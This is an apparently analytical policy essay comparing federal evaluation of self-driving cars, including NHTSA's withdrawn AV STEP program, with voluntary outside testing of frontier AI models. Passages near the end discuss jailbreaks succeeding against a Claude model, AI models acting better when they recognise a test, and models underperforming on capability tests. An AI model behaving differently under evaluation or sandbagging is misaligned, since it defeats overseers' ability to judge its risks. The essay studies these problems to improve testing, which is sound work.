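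Investigators also found that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager at the time. It did not publish a self-assessment until that November. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate these documents and decide whether each company had suitable safeguards, including a way to check that its operators were paying attention. The second recommendation matters more, because a company could still treat a compulsory self-assessment as marketing if nobody read it critically. A reviewer who asked Uber for its safety plan would have discovered that there was none.

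NHTSA adopted neither recommendation. In 2020 it set up AV TEST, a website where companies and state governments could volunteer information about their testing. An association of independent truck drivers asked the agency to require these submissions. FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory* reports that NHTSA considered this outside the initiative's scope.

The crash reporting order of 2021, by contrast, required companies to report every crash that met its criteria. By January 2025, 42 companies had reported crashes involving an ADS under the order, nearly twice the 23 that had published a self-assessment by mid-2020. The comparison is rough, because the industry changed in those years and a crash report contains different information from a self-assessment.

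### What AV STEP would have required

AV STEP was also voluntary, but far more demanding. NHTSA (2025) opened it to vehicle manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators and system integrators, the companies that fit a developer's software into a particular vehicle. Participants had to keep operational control of the vehicles, which suited robotaxi fleets but ruled out privately owned cars, including the few Level 3 models on sale, in which the software drives under limited conditions and may ask the human to take over. Level 2 systems were not eligible.

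The program had two steps. Step 1 was for vehicles with fallback personnel, trained people who watch the ADS continuously and take control to prevent an accident. A company at this step could argue that a human would catch a particular error. Step 2 was for vehicles that drove without such people at least some of the time. A company could apply for it directly, but had to show that the software could handle everything in its operational design domain.

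NHTSA planned to assess how carefully each company had worked rather than test its vehicles, because it believed no available method could conclusively establish that an ADS was safe. The main evidence would be a safety case, which each applicant would have to pay an independent assessor to examine. The assessor would check, for example, whether the company had identified the hazards, whether its simulations were accurate enough to rely on, and whether it had a sound way of keeping the safety case up to date. The assessor would also decide which industry standards were relevant and whether the company met each one fully, partly or not at all.

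The assessment also covered the company's safety management system, which is how it assigns responsibility for safety and deals with warnings. As an example of what an assessor should look for, NHTSA gave a company with an excellent written policy on reporting hazards but managers who care mostly about launch dates, so engineers may learn to keep quiet. The assessor would also consider how long staff worked, how many vehicles each remote helper looked after, and how quickly someone could remove a stalled car from the road. In the Tempe case, a track test of Uber's car might have revealed the software's trouble with pedestrians, but not the missing safety plan.

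An assessor whom the applicant chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. NHTSA therefore barred assessors from having a financial interest in the applicant or charging a fee that depended on the outcome. Applicants had to disclose other assessments they had begun, so that a company could not quietly drop a critical assessor and hire a friendlier one. The assessor's report had to state whether the company had withheld documents or data, and NHTSA could talk to the assessor without restriction. A favorable report did not guarantee admission.

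The agency would then settle the terms with each applicant, including where the company could operate and with how many vehicles. Participants would report every three months on the miles driven in each zip code, sudden braking, and each time someone had to go out and recover a vehicle. They would report crashes and traffic violations separately, soon after they happened. If a company planned a change that went beyond agreed limits, an assessor would have to say whether it undermined the earlier assessment. If it did, the company would need NHTSA's written approval before making the change. Otherwise, it would only have to give seven days' notice.

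NHTSA planned to publish its decisions and the terms it set, along with each operation's vehicle numbers, zip codes and recoveries. It had not decided whether to publish mileage. Without mileage, outsiders could count a company's crashes but could not calculate its crashes per mile, which they would need to compare companies.

Applicants whose vehicles did not meet federal safety standards could gain an exemption that let them legally put the vehicles on the road, while those with compliant vehicles gained only admission to the program. NHTSA wrote that admission would not assure safety and would show only that the company had followed a well-documented engineering process and had the resources to manage the risks.

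### The comments and the withdrawal

The car industry welcomed AV STEP at first. When NHTSA announced the plan in December 2024, John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called it "a positive step forward" and a way to get more automated vehicles on the road under federal oversight, according to ArcaMax. The Alliance represents nearly all the major carmakers except Tesla.

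The group's formal comment three months later was much less supportive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) wrote that for most potential applicants, the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit of joining. It objected to quarterly reports, to tracking zip codes for a system that might work on any highway in the country, and to reporting crashes when the ADS was switched off. It also wanted companies to report traffic violations only when police had issued a ticket. Otherwise, NHTSA might have received a report each time a car exceeded the speed limit, but the group's proposal would have excluded every violation that no officer saw.

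Two of its objections concerned central parts of the program. It doubted that independent bodies could do the assessments, and asked NHTSA to let companies certify their own safety cases, as they already certify compliance with the federal standards. That would have left little difference between AV STEP and a longer self-assessment. It also asked that participants be exempt from state rules on the design and performance of automated vehicles. NHTSA had instead proposed that participants comply with all state and local laws, so a company would have taken on federal oversight and still needed any permits that states required.

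Safety groups thought the program demanded too little. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's client alert, quotes the National Safety Council's advice to change the program from "voluntary to mandatory"; the council argued that unproven technology does not belong on unpredictable public roads. A federation of 37 transport unions titled its comment *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025). NACTO, an association of city transport officials, called for strong local oversight and more transparency. In Krisher's *US proposes voluntary guidelines for self-driving vehicles in waning days of Biden administration* (2024), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said the reporting of crashes and other problems was one of the plan's few good points.

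NHTSA attributed its withdrawal in June 2026 mainly to the lack of interest. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency had intended to oversee a substantial share of automated driving through the program, but concluded from the comments that participation would be "minimal". It also cited the doubts about independent assessors and the disagreement over state rules. It said it was pursuing the same goals through a wider exemption program for research and demonstrations, faster handling of ordinary exemptions, and a slimmer crash reporting order.

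Exemptions and crash reports do not replace what AV STEP would have done for vehicles that already meet the federal standards. Exemptions are for vehicles that do not meet those standards, and crash reports arrive after the crash. The performance standard NHTSA has begun working on could eventually fill the gap.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence against voluntary evaluation than it might seem, because the program never opened and so no company turned it down. Companies that comment on a proposal are also bargaining. They have reason to say they will stay away unless the terms improve, and some might have joined anyway. In 2025 NHTSA guessed that about 60 companies would be eligible, five a year would apply, and 29 would be taking part by the seventh year. By 2026 it believed the commenters over its own forecast, under an administration that had announced different priorities for automated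 vehicles.

The agency could have responded to the comments by asking for less. In 2025 it had considered an entry level at which companies with compliant vehicles would report data without any technical review, but rejected it because the public might mistake admission for approval and serious applicants might settle for the easier level. The agency could also have made evaluation compulsory, as the National Safety Council wanted. It has the authority to demand information from manufacturers, and had used that authority for the crash reporting order.

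### What a company that needed no exemption would have gained

The industry complained mostly of burden, but the financial cost was small for the companies that do most of the driverless driving in the United States. NHTSA estimated that an independent assessment would cost $800,000 on average. A company that had to pay for one in full would have spent roughly $900,000 on its application, then about $212,000 a year on reports and amendments. The application would have been a serious expense for a startup with a dozen test cars, but Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024.

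Participation had other disadvantages that were harder to quantify. AV STEP barred participants from carrying members of the public in vehicles with fallback personnel, because needing such personnel suggested that the software was not ready. A company lawfully doing this outside the program would have had to stop before it could enroll those vehicles. It would also have had to wait for approval of major changes, while competitors outside the program could make theirs freely.

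Joining also risked public failure. If NHTSA became worried about a participant, it could restrict the operation or suspend it from the program, and it would publish the suspension. A suspended company with compliant vehicles could have kept driving, since it had never needed the program's permission, but a government website would have listed it as suspended. A competitor with worse software that had never applied would have had no such listing. NHTSA's main sanction therefore worked only on companies that cared about their reputation, and it gave those same companies a reason not to join.

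NHTSA hoped that cities, insurers and business partners would give companies a reason to join AV STEP. A city might be more willing to welcome a robotaxi service that had been through a federal review, an insurer might charge it less, and a supermarket might prefer a delivery company that had been reviewed. As more companies joined, the rest might worry about how their absence looked. These reasons are plausible, but none of these outside parties had committed to requiring AV STEP, and the agency conceded that companies with compliant vehicles might have a "less obvious interest" in it. Companies whose vehicles legally need an exemption have a much more dependable reason to accept supervision.

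The number of companies that join is also a poor measure of a voluntary scheme's reach. Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the country, so an NHTSA scheme that included only Waymo would have covered most driverless miles, while one with thirty small developers but not Waymo would have covered very few.

### Voluntary evaluation of general AI

Few companies can train the most capable general AI models, so a handful of agreements can cover most of the field. No federal law requires frontier developers to let outsiders examine their models, so they are all like a carmaker that needs no exemption. Several have still allowed outsiders to examine their models.

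In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, and work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still relies on voluntary agreements, and focuses on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

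In one early test, published in November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart evaluated a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried known tricks for getting a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse, and in most cases the tricks worked. Anthropic had given them access before release, but by the time the results were published, the model had been available for about four weeks. The institute had set no pass mark and had no power to delay a release.

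Government testing lets AI developers benefit from federal agencies' classified knowledge about weapons. Companies need this knowledge to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, but they cannot lawfully gather it themselves. AV STEP offered carmakers no similar benefit, because NHTSA had no comparable secret knowledge about driving and Waymo knew far more about its own cars than the agency did.

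Private evaluators have recently gained more access inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they write, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

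Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but the law requires banks to give examiners access to their records and lets the regulator order changes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company and, within the limits on redaction, the public, but it could not require Anthropic to act.

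The agreed scope at OpenAI has a similar weakness, because an assessor can do excellent work on the questions in its agreement and learn nothing about the ones outside it. AV STEP would have given every assessor the same minimum list of subjects, so a company could not have steered the assessment away from a weak spot. But AI evaluation methods change so quickly that a fixed list might soon omit the most important danger, and an assessor who works inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to list.

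Readers of a redacted report usually cannot tell whether a missing passage was a trade secret or the main finding. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, it thought less of the company's monitoring than the published evidence would have suggested, because it had seen examples withheld from the public version. Seeing them gave METR a more accurate view, but the public had to take METR's word for the reason. Under AV STEP, companies could have asked NHTSA to keep some material confidential, but NHTSA would have seen the material and decided whether to withhold it from the public.

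Delay matters too. A robotaxi company may use the same type of car for years, so a report that is three months late still describes what is on the road, but a frontier developer may have replaced its AI model by then.

The arrangements also depend on employees feeling free to talk to assessors, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they do. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.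 Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public record does not show who is right. A company that lets outsiders in still has secrets to protect, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. About a month later, the company agreed to let METR work inside it, so it evidently did not object to METR itself. Much will depend on whether employees know exactly what they may tell METR's people and believe they can safely do so.

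California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators among those recipients. A developer that wants its employees to speak frankly to evaluators can permit this in its agreements and its own rules, but it can also change those rules later.

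### When voluntary schemes hold

Some voluntary schemes in the car industry have worked well. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car without the driver to avoid a collision, to nearly all their new cars by September 2022. NHTSA estimated then that the promise would bring the technology to buyers three years sooner than a rule could. NHTSA and an insurers' research institute published each company's progress. By the end of 2023, the carmakers had largely done what they promised.

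This promise had several advantages over AV STEP. Anyone could check it by counting the cars that had the technology. Nearly every major carmaker made it at the same time, so none had to worry that a competitor would save money by staying out. The technology was also a selling point, and the companies already knew how to build it. Above all, the carmakers promised to install a device, which reveals much less about a company than opening its safety records does.

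The terms the carmakers accepted in 2016 were also fairly undemanding. NHTSA's binding 2024 standard required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The voluntary promise included nothing like this. The carmakers kept that promise, but their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the much stricter standard in court in January 2025. In July 2026, Venable still listed the rule among NHTSA's unfinished business.

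Frontier developers made their agreements under some of the same favorable conditions. There are few of them, journalists and customers notice what each one does, and a company that lets in assessors puts some pressure on the others. Several of their leaders also expect Congress to regulate them, and a company may prefer to develop a method of assessment itself before a legislature chooses one. Developers would have less to gain from an arrangement that slowed them down or embarrassed them if Congress showed that it would never act, or if a competitor gained a clear lead by cutting its safety work.

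A voluntary scheme also can't do much about a developer that never joins. A reckless self-driving car company with a small fleet mostly endangers people where it drives, but a single very capable AI model could do damage far more widely. A scheme that covered four of the five leading AI developers might therefore miss most of the risk.

Defenders of voluntary evaluation reply that it prepares the way for binding requirements, since a government cannot sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to carry out. NHTSA argued along these lines that the data and methods for a binding standard did not yet exist, and that AV STEP would help create them. The program would have shown which measurements predicted crashes, and it might have encouraged more firms to become competent assessors. Even the Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepted the general idea. It asked NHTSA to collect only the data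 needed to write an objective standard, to which companies could then certify their own vehicles.

The argument is sound, but the data would have been flawed. Careful companies are more likely to volunteer, so NHTSA would have learned most about the developers it had least reason to worry about. NHTSA was also inclined to let each participant propose some of its own measures, so one company might have counted any moderately hard braking and another only emergency stops. The more honest company would then have looked worse. A regulator could learn from such reports how to examine a developer, but could not use them to rank developers or estimate how common a fault was across the industry.

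For general AI, learning how to examine a developer may be more urgent. Nobody has much experience placing outsiders inside a frontier developer. METR and the other assessors can find out how many people the work takes, which records they need to see, and how often the company's desire for secrecy gets in the way. Amodei's proposed federal law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and Congress could write that requirement far better after a year or two of this experience. Congress could also borrow AV STEP's rules on assessors, including the ban on fees that depend on the result and the duty to disclose abandoned assessments. NHTSA worked out these rules in detail, although the program never had an applicant, and little in them is specific to cars.

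## Whether tests can measure competence

If a government makes evaluation compulsory, the simplest requirement is a performance test with a fixed pass mark. Companies know the rule in advance, and a well-connected company has to pass the same test as any other. NHTSA has regulated brakes, tires and seat belts this way since the 1960s. Driving software is harder to test, partly because courts have been strict about what counts as a test.

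### What courts have required of a federal standard

A federal safety standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and use objective terms. Courts have read the first condition generously. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), a case about truck air brakes, the Ninth Circuit found no direct evidence that shorter stopping distances would prevent any particular number of accidents. It still accepted that there was a safety need, because a heavy truck that takes much longer to stop than the cars around it is plainly dangerous in an emergency.

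A standard can be "practicable" even if the technology it requires does not yet exist. In 1972 Chrysler and other carmakers asked the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit to strike down a standard that in effect required airbags, which they said were not ready. The court held that NHTSA could require technology that was still being developed, but that the agency should consider extending the deadline or dropping the plan if development went badly.

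The truck brake case shows what happens when an agency doesn't do that. NHTSA first proposed that trucks stop within 217 feet from 60 miles per hour, then relaxed the figure in steps to 293 feet. Some trucks met the requirement easily, and antilock devices already worked on some cars and aircraft. But once the antilock systems were mass-produced for trucks, three spot checks found that between 48 and 65 percent of them were not working properly. Some drivers disconnected the warning lights. Yet more than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency had to make reasonably sure its rules did not leave the roads more dangerous than before.

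The Sixth Circuit struck down the part of the airbag standard that specified the test dummy because it was not objective. Makers had to crash cars with a dummy inside and measure the forces on it. NHTSA had taken the dummy's specifications from a document by SAE, the engineering body. They didn't settle how stiff the neck should be, how far the chest should give way or how to build the head, so two dummies could both meet them and record quite different forces in the same crash. NHTSA replied that no better dummy was available and promised not to penalize a maker if NHTSA concluded that a difference between dummies explained a failed test. The court called this promise illusory because it relied on NHTSA's judgment when the law required measurements. According to a technical paper by Rhule, NHTSA developed new dummy specifications after the decision and gave them their own part of the federal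 regulations in 1973.

NHTSA can require a carmaker to develop a safety device that doesn't exist yet, but it can't leave the carmaker to develop the instrument for testing it. By the same reasoning, NHTSA could probably require better driving than any current software can manage, as long as it first had an objective way to measure driving.

### Why brakes are easier to test than judgment

The 1970 truck proposal specified the speed, the grip of the road surface and a 12-foot lane the truck had to stay in. A test crew can reproduce these conditions and measure the stopping distance in feet. The result is also informative about ordinary roads, because the physics of braking is the same whether or not a cyclist is nearby. Everyone agreed on what good braking was, although the antilock failures show that a test of a new truck can miss faults that develop later.

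It is often unclear what good driving is. In its 2020 consultation paper, NHTSA distinguished traffic rules for which compliance is easy to measure, such as a posted speed limit, from rules that require judgment, such as those against driving recklessly or too fast for the conditions. NHTSA suggested that software might satisfy the second kind indirectly, by always keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front and leaving more room in rain or darkness.

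An engineer can calculate a safe following distance. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 44 feet per second. If its software takes half a second to react when the car in front brakes, and both cars brake equally hard, it needs a gap of at least 22 feet. It needs more if the car in front has better brakes. NHTSA's researchers have worked on a more general measure, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric. It is used to calculate, at each moment, whether a crash would follow if other road users made the worst possible moves and the automated car made its best response.

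Such measures replace part of the judgment with calculation, but someone still has to choose the assumptions. A car that must allow for every pedestrian suddenly running into the road will drive very slowly through a city and may never merge onto a busy street. If the software may assume that pedestrians stay on the sidewalk, the car will sometimes hit one. The measures also don't show whether a car can drive competently, since one that stayed parked would get a perfect score.

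The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. If a tester varied ten conditions of a single left turn across traffic, such as the speed of the oncoming car, the light, the rain and the position of a pedestrian, with five settings for each, there would be nearly ten million combinations. A test track running 100 trials a day would need more than 260 years to try them all. A computer simulation could run them much faster, but someone would then have to show that the simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does.

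Track tests would also bring back the dummy problem, because they need artificial pedestrians, cyclists and cars. One company's system may rely on cameras while another's relies on radar or lidar, and a foam pedestrian that looks like a person on camera may reflect radar quite differently from a human body. To satisfy the 1972 ruling, NHTSA would have to specify these objects' appearance, reflectivity and movement precisely enough for a manufacturer to reproduce the agency's results.

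Finally, NHTSA could test whether a system stays within its operational design domain. The agency considered requiring, for example, that a vehicle whose system works only below 30 miles per hour be unable to drive itself any faster until an update let it do so safely. This rule is sensible and quite easy to test, but passing the test would show little about how well the car drives within its limits.

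### The planned performance standard

NHTSA now intends to break driving down into behavioral competencies, defined things a system must be able to do, such as stopping for a school bus, according to the Department of Transportation's July 2026 regulatory agenda. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the agenda as anticipating tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA also wants measures that predict, and then track, safety outcomes for each competency. These measures could be very useful, because if cars that passed a school bus test kept illegally driving past stopped buses, the agency would learn that the test was bad.

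In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said he wants a maker to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Self-certification depends on this certainty, because a maker that declares its own vehicle compliant, and faces penalties if it is wrong, must be able to run the test itself and get the same result as NHTSA. NHTSA also wrote in its July notice that test procedures must let the manufacturer ensure that its vehicle complies. But a maker could be certain that its car had passed every test, and so complied, and still not know how often it would crash.

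Officials hope to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley considers it "not at all clear" that they will, and past experience supports that doubt. NHTSA proposed its standard for electronic stability control in 2006, when the technology was already proven, but the standard did not apply until model year 2012.

The next formal step is the advance notice, which the government's agenda scheduled for October 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reported on September 8 that NHTSA was still preparing the notice, and the agency does not appear to have published it by early December. A delay would not be unusual, since the department's trucking agency had by then missed its own August date for a proposal on automated trucks. The strategy's aims include "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency",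 according to the US Department of Transportation's September press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), but the tests do not yet exist.

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a partnership between NHTSA and an SAE affiliate that is meant to help design the tests. The partnership's budget of $5 million over three years is small for the job. By NHTSA's estimate for AV STEP, that would pay for about six independent assessments of individual companies. If the partnership started when NHTSA announced it in July 2026, it will run until the summer of 2029, several months after officials' target date for finishing.

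SAE knows the technology well, and the engineers who build these systems know better than anyone where the systems fail. But the vague test dummy specifications in the airbag case came from an SAE document that SAE's own committee regarded as a guide, not a rigid specification. NHTSA will have to turn whatever the partnership produces into a measurement that a court would accept.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

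A regulator could track deaths per mile instead of testing separate skills. This rate directly measures how well a driver achieves the purpose of arriving without killing anyone, whatever sensors or software the car uses, but it is difficult to use because deaths are rare.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how far automated cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Suppose an automated fleet has the same death rate as American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and deaths occur at random. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is then e^(−*rm*), where *r* is the death rate per mile and *rm* is the expected number of deaths. This chance falls to 5 percent when *rm* reaches about 3.0, which at the American rate takes about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can say with 95 percent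 confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The easiest version of the test requires a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of passing the easiest version. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within about 20 percent would require roughly 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

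Waymo's cars have now driven about as many miles as the simplest calculation requires. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence about injuries, because they are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 200 injuries over Waymo's distance. Waymo counts crashes instead of injured people and compares itself with drivers in similar conditions, so its figures would differ somewhat. Still, an 82 percent reduction in numbers of that size is far too large to be chance. A badly chosen human comparison could make the result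 misleading, and Waymo did the analysis itself, but the comparison would have to be very wrong to account for the whole reduction.

The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars were 82 percent less deadly, we would expect about 0.5. These numbers are too small to tell apart reliably, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time.

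It is reasonable to guess that a company with far fewer injury crashes also causes fewer deaths, since many of the same mistakes lead to both, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Software could prevent thousands of minor collisions at junctions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. Waymo has also driven mostly on city streets, where speeds are lower. If human drivers in those conditions had half the national death rate, the required distance without a death would double to 550 million miles.

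The calculation also assumes a constant death rate. Waymo accumulated its miles over several years while changing its software, its vehicles and the places where it operated, so the evidence comes from a mixture of old and new systems. On a strict reading, a major update would restart the count. Few people would insist on that, because most updates fix faults. But the Cruise car that hit a bus and the antilock brakes both show that a change in conditions or equipment can produce a fault that earlier experience didn't reveal.

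A regulator also could not practically require 270 million driverless miles before allowing a large driverless service, because Waymo could collect that many only by running one. The regulator could instead require fewer miles from a limited service and let the service grow as the evidence accumulated.

### The same arithmetic for general AI

The calculation applies to any failure that occurs at random. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI model fails no more than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million uses without a failure. That sounds more manageable than 275 million miles, because a tester can run many copies of a model at once without endangering people on the road. At one cent per use, the test would cost $30,000, but at ten dollars per use, which is more realistic for a long programming task, it would cost $30 million.

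But AI models are also used far more often. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, which a popular model can reach within days. That would be acceptable for many kinds of failure, such as giving a bad recipe. If a failure meant useful help with a biological weapon, a thousand would be far too many, and even one in a billion uses might be. Showing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses would take 3 billion uses without a failure.

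Testers also have to notice the failures. A car crash is usually obvious, but a legal document or computer program with a subtle error may look correct. Nobody can read 3 million long answers, so testers use other software to grade them. If the grader misses half of all failures, the test needs 6 million answers to support the same claim. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, human experts must examine 3,000 false alarms in 3 million answers.

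The most doubtful assumption is that the tested uses represent how people will use the model. A developer can sample past conversations, but people may use a new model for tasks they never gave the old one. Some will try to make it fail. A person who wants dangerous instructions can try hundreds of wordings and then share the one that works, after which failures are no longer rare or random. Testing the model on three million ordinary questions would reveal almost nothing about how it responds to such attempts. Testers look for these weaknesses by attacking the model, which is valuable, but the number of unsuccessful attacks does not show how often the model will fail in public use.

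### A model's best performance and its worst

Many AI tests were designed to measure how difficult a problem a model can solve. Such tests suit buyers who want to know what is possible and governments worried about dangerous abilities, because one success at designing a cyberattack shows that the model can do it. For safety in everyday use, how often the model gets easy things wrong matters more.

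Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the group started from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

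The group chose questions that had already caused trouble, so 86 percent doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in general. The drop from one score to the other is more informative. Small chances of error add up over repeated tries, so a model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each of five independent tries will get all five right only about 86 percent of the time. Asking each question once can't distinguish a model that always fails a few questions from one that has a small chance of failing each one. Developers can warn users about the first weakness more easily than the second.

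The result also casts doubt on the comparison between a driving test and a driver's license. An examiner who watches a teenager stop correctly at two red lights can be fairly confident about the third, because a person who can see a red light in the morning can normally see it in the afternoon. With software, a slightly different image may produce a different answer. Driving systems have sensors and safeguards that a general AI model lacks, so the exam's scores don't apply to them, but the lesson for test design still does. A regulator should repeat each trial many times with small changes. Even then, 300 perfect stops at a school bus would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system fails at no more than one such stop in a hundred.

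### Systems that behave differently when tested

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception.

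The test was easy to recognize because the car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds, with its wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

The features that made the test fair also made it easy to cheat. The Sixth Circuit insisted that a maker must know the test conditions and be able to reproduce them, so the maker's software can recognize them too. A driving test with a standard foam pedestrian on a standard track would have the same weakness. Even if a company didn't intend to cheat, months of practice on the official course could produce software that drives better there than on public roads.

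Owens's proposal to write each test as a range of conditions, and let NHTSA choose among them, would help with this. NHTSA considered something similar in 2020, with artificial vehicles and pedestrians that could vary in speed, distance, angle and size. The maker would know the range and could test its car throughout it, but could not prepare for one particular trial. This should satisfy the objectivity rule, because anyone could repeat the test once NHTSA had chosen the conditions. Morrison's certainty would be harder to achieve, since a maker would have to be confident about the whole range. Checks on public roads, like those that exposed Volkswagen, would be a further safeguard.

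AI models can also distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to. Test questions often look artificial, with tidy scenarios and convenient opportunities to misbehave, and a capable model can notice this. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real target. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate probably reflects both real improvement and better behavior when a situation looks like a test, but the rate alone can't show how much is due to each.

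Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also watch how a model behaves after release, much as the West Virginia researchers measured cars on the road. But the Volkswagen software detected tests from a few signals that investigators could identify once they had the code. An AI model may have no single piece of code that detects tests, and a better model may respond to clues that the testers overlooked.

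Tests of ability raise a somewhat different problem, because a model that does worse on a test than it could in practice might seem too weak to be dangerous. A good score is harder to fake, so a test is still trustworthy when it finds a dangerous ability, but less so when it finds none.

### What imperfect tests can still catch

Defenders of testing can accept all these limits and still want a test. NHTSA's crash tests cover only a few of the ways cars collide, and nobody proposes abolishing them for that reason. The obstacle course that NHTSA outlined in 2020 could likewise set a baseline that all driving software should meet.

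Regulators already know some of the failures that such a baseline should include. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal, and some drove through freeway construction zones at speed, which led to a recall. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about what it called a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Fischer recounts that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA set no performance standard in the letter and only told developers to bring solutions to a meeting.

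Each of these could become a behavioral competency with a measurable result. For a school bus, NHTSA could specify the bus, its flashing lights and the direction of approach, then measure whether the car stops far enough away and stays there until the lights go off. This test leaves little to opinion, and almost everyone agrees on the right behavior, unlike for a merge in heavy traffic.

Tests of this kind are good at finding common faults. If a system fails at a school bus one time in ten, 30 trials have a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault, but if it fails one time in a thousand, they have only a 3 percent chance. A failed test is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, while a pass rules out only the more frequent faults. Federal standards currently include no such tests, so even ruling out those faults would be an improvement.

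The main risk is that people will treat a pass as proof of safety, and companies would certainly advertise a pass. American car law offers some protection through recalls. NHTSA has noted that the vast majority of recalls have nothing to do with its standards, so a pass would not end a company's responsibility, and the agency could still act on faults that no test had covered.

The argument is stronger for general AI in one respect, because once someone has found a trick that gets a model to give dangerous instructions, testers can easily try it, and thousands of variations, on every later model. A developer has no good excuse for releasing a new model without checking for a known weakness of the old one. These checks require no theory of what a safe model is, so a government could make them compulsory soon and add to them after each incident.

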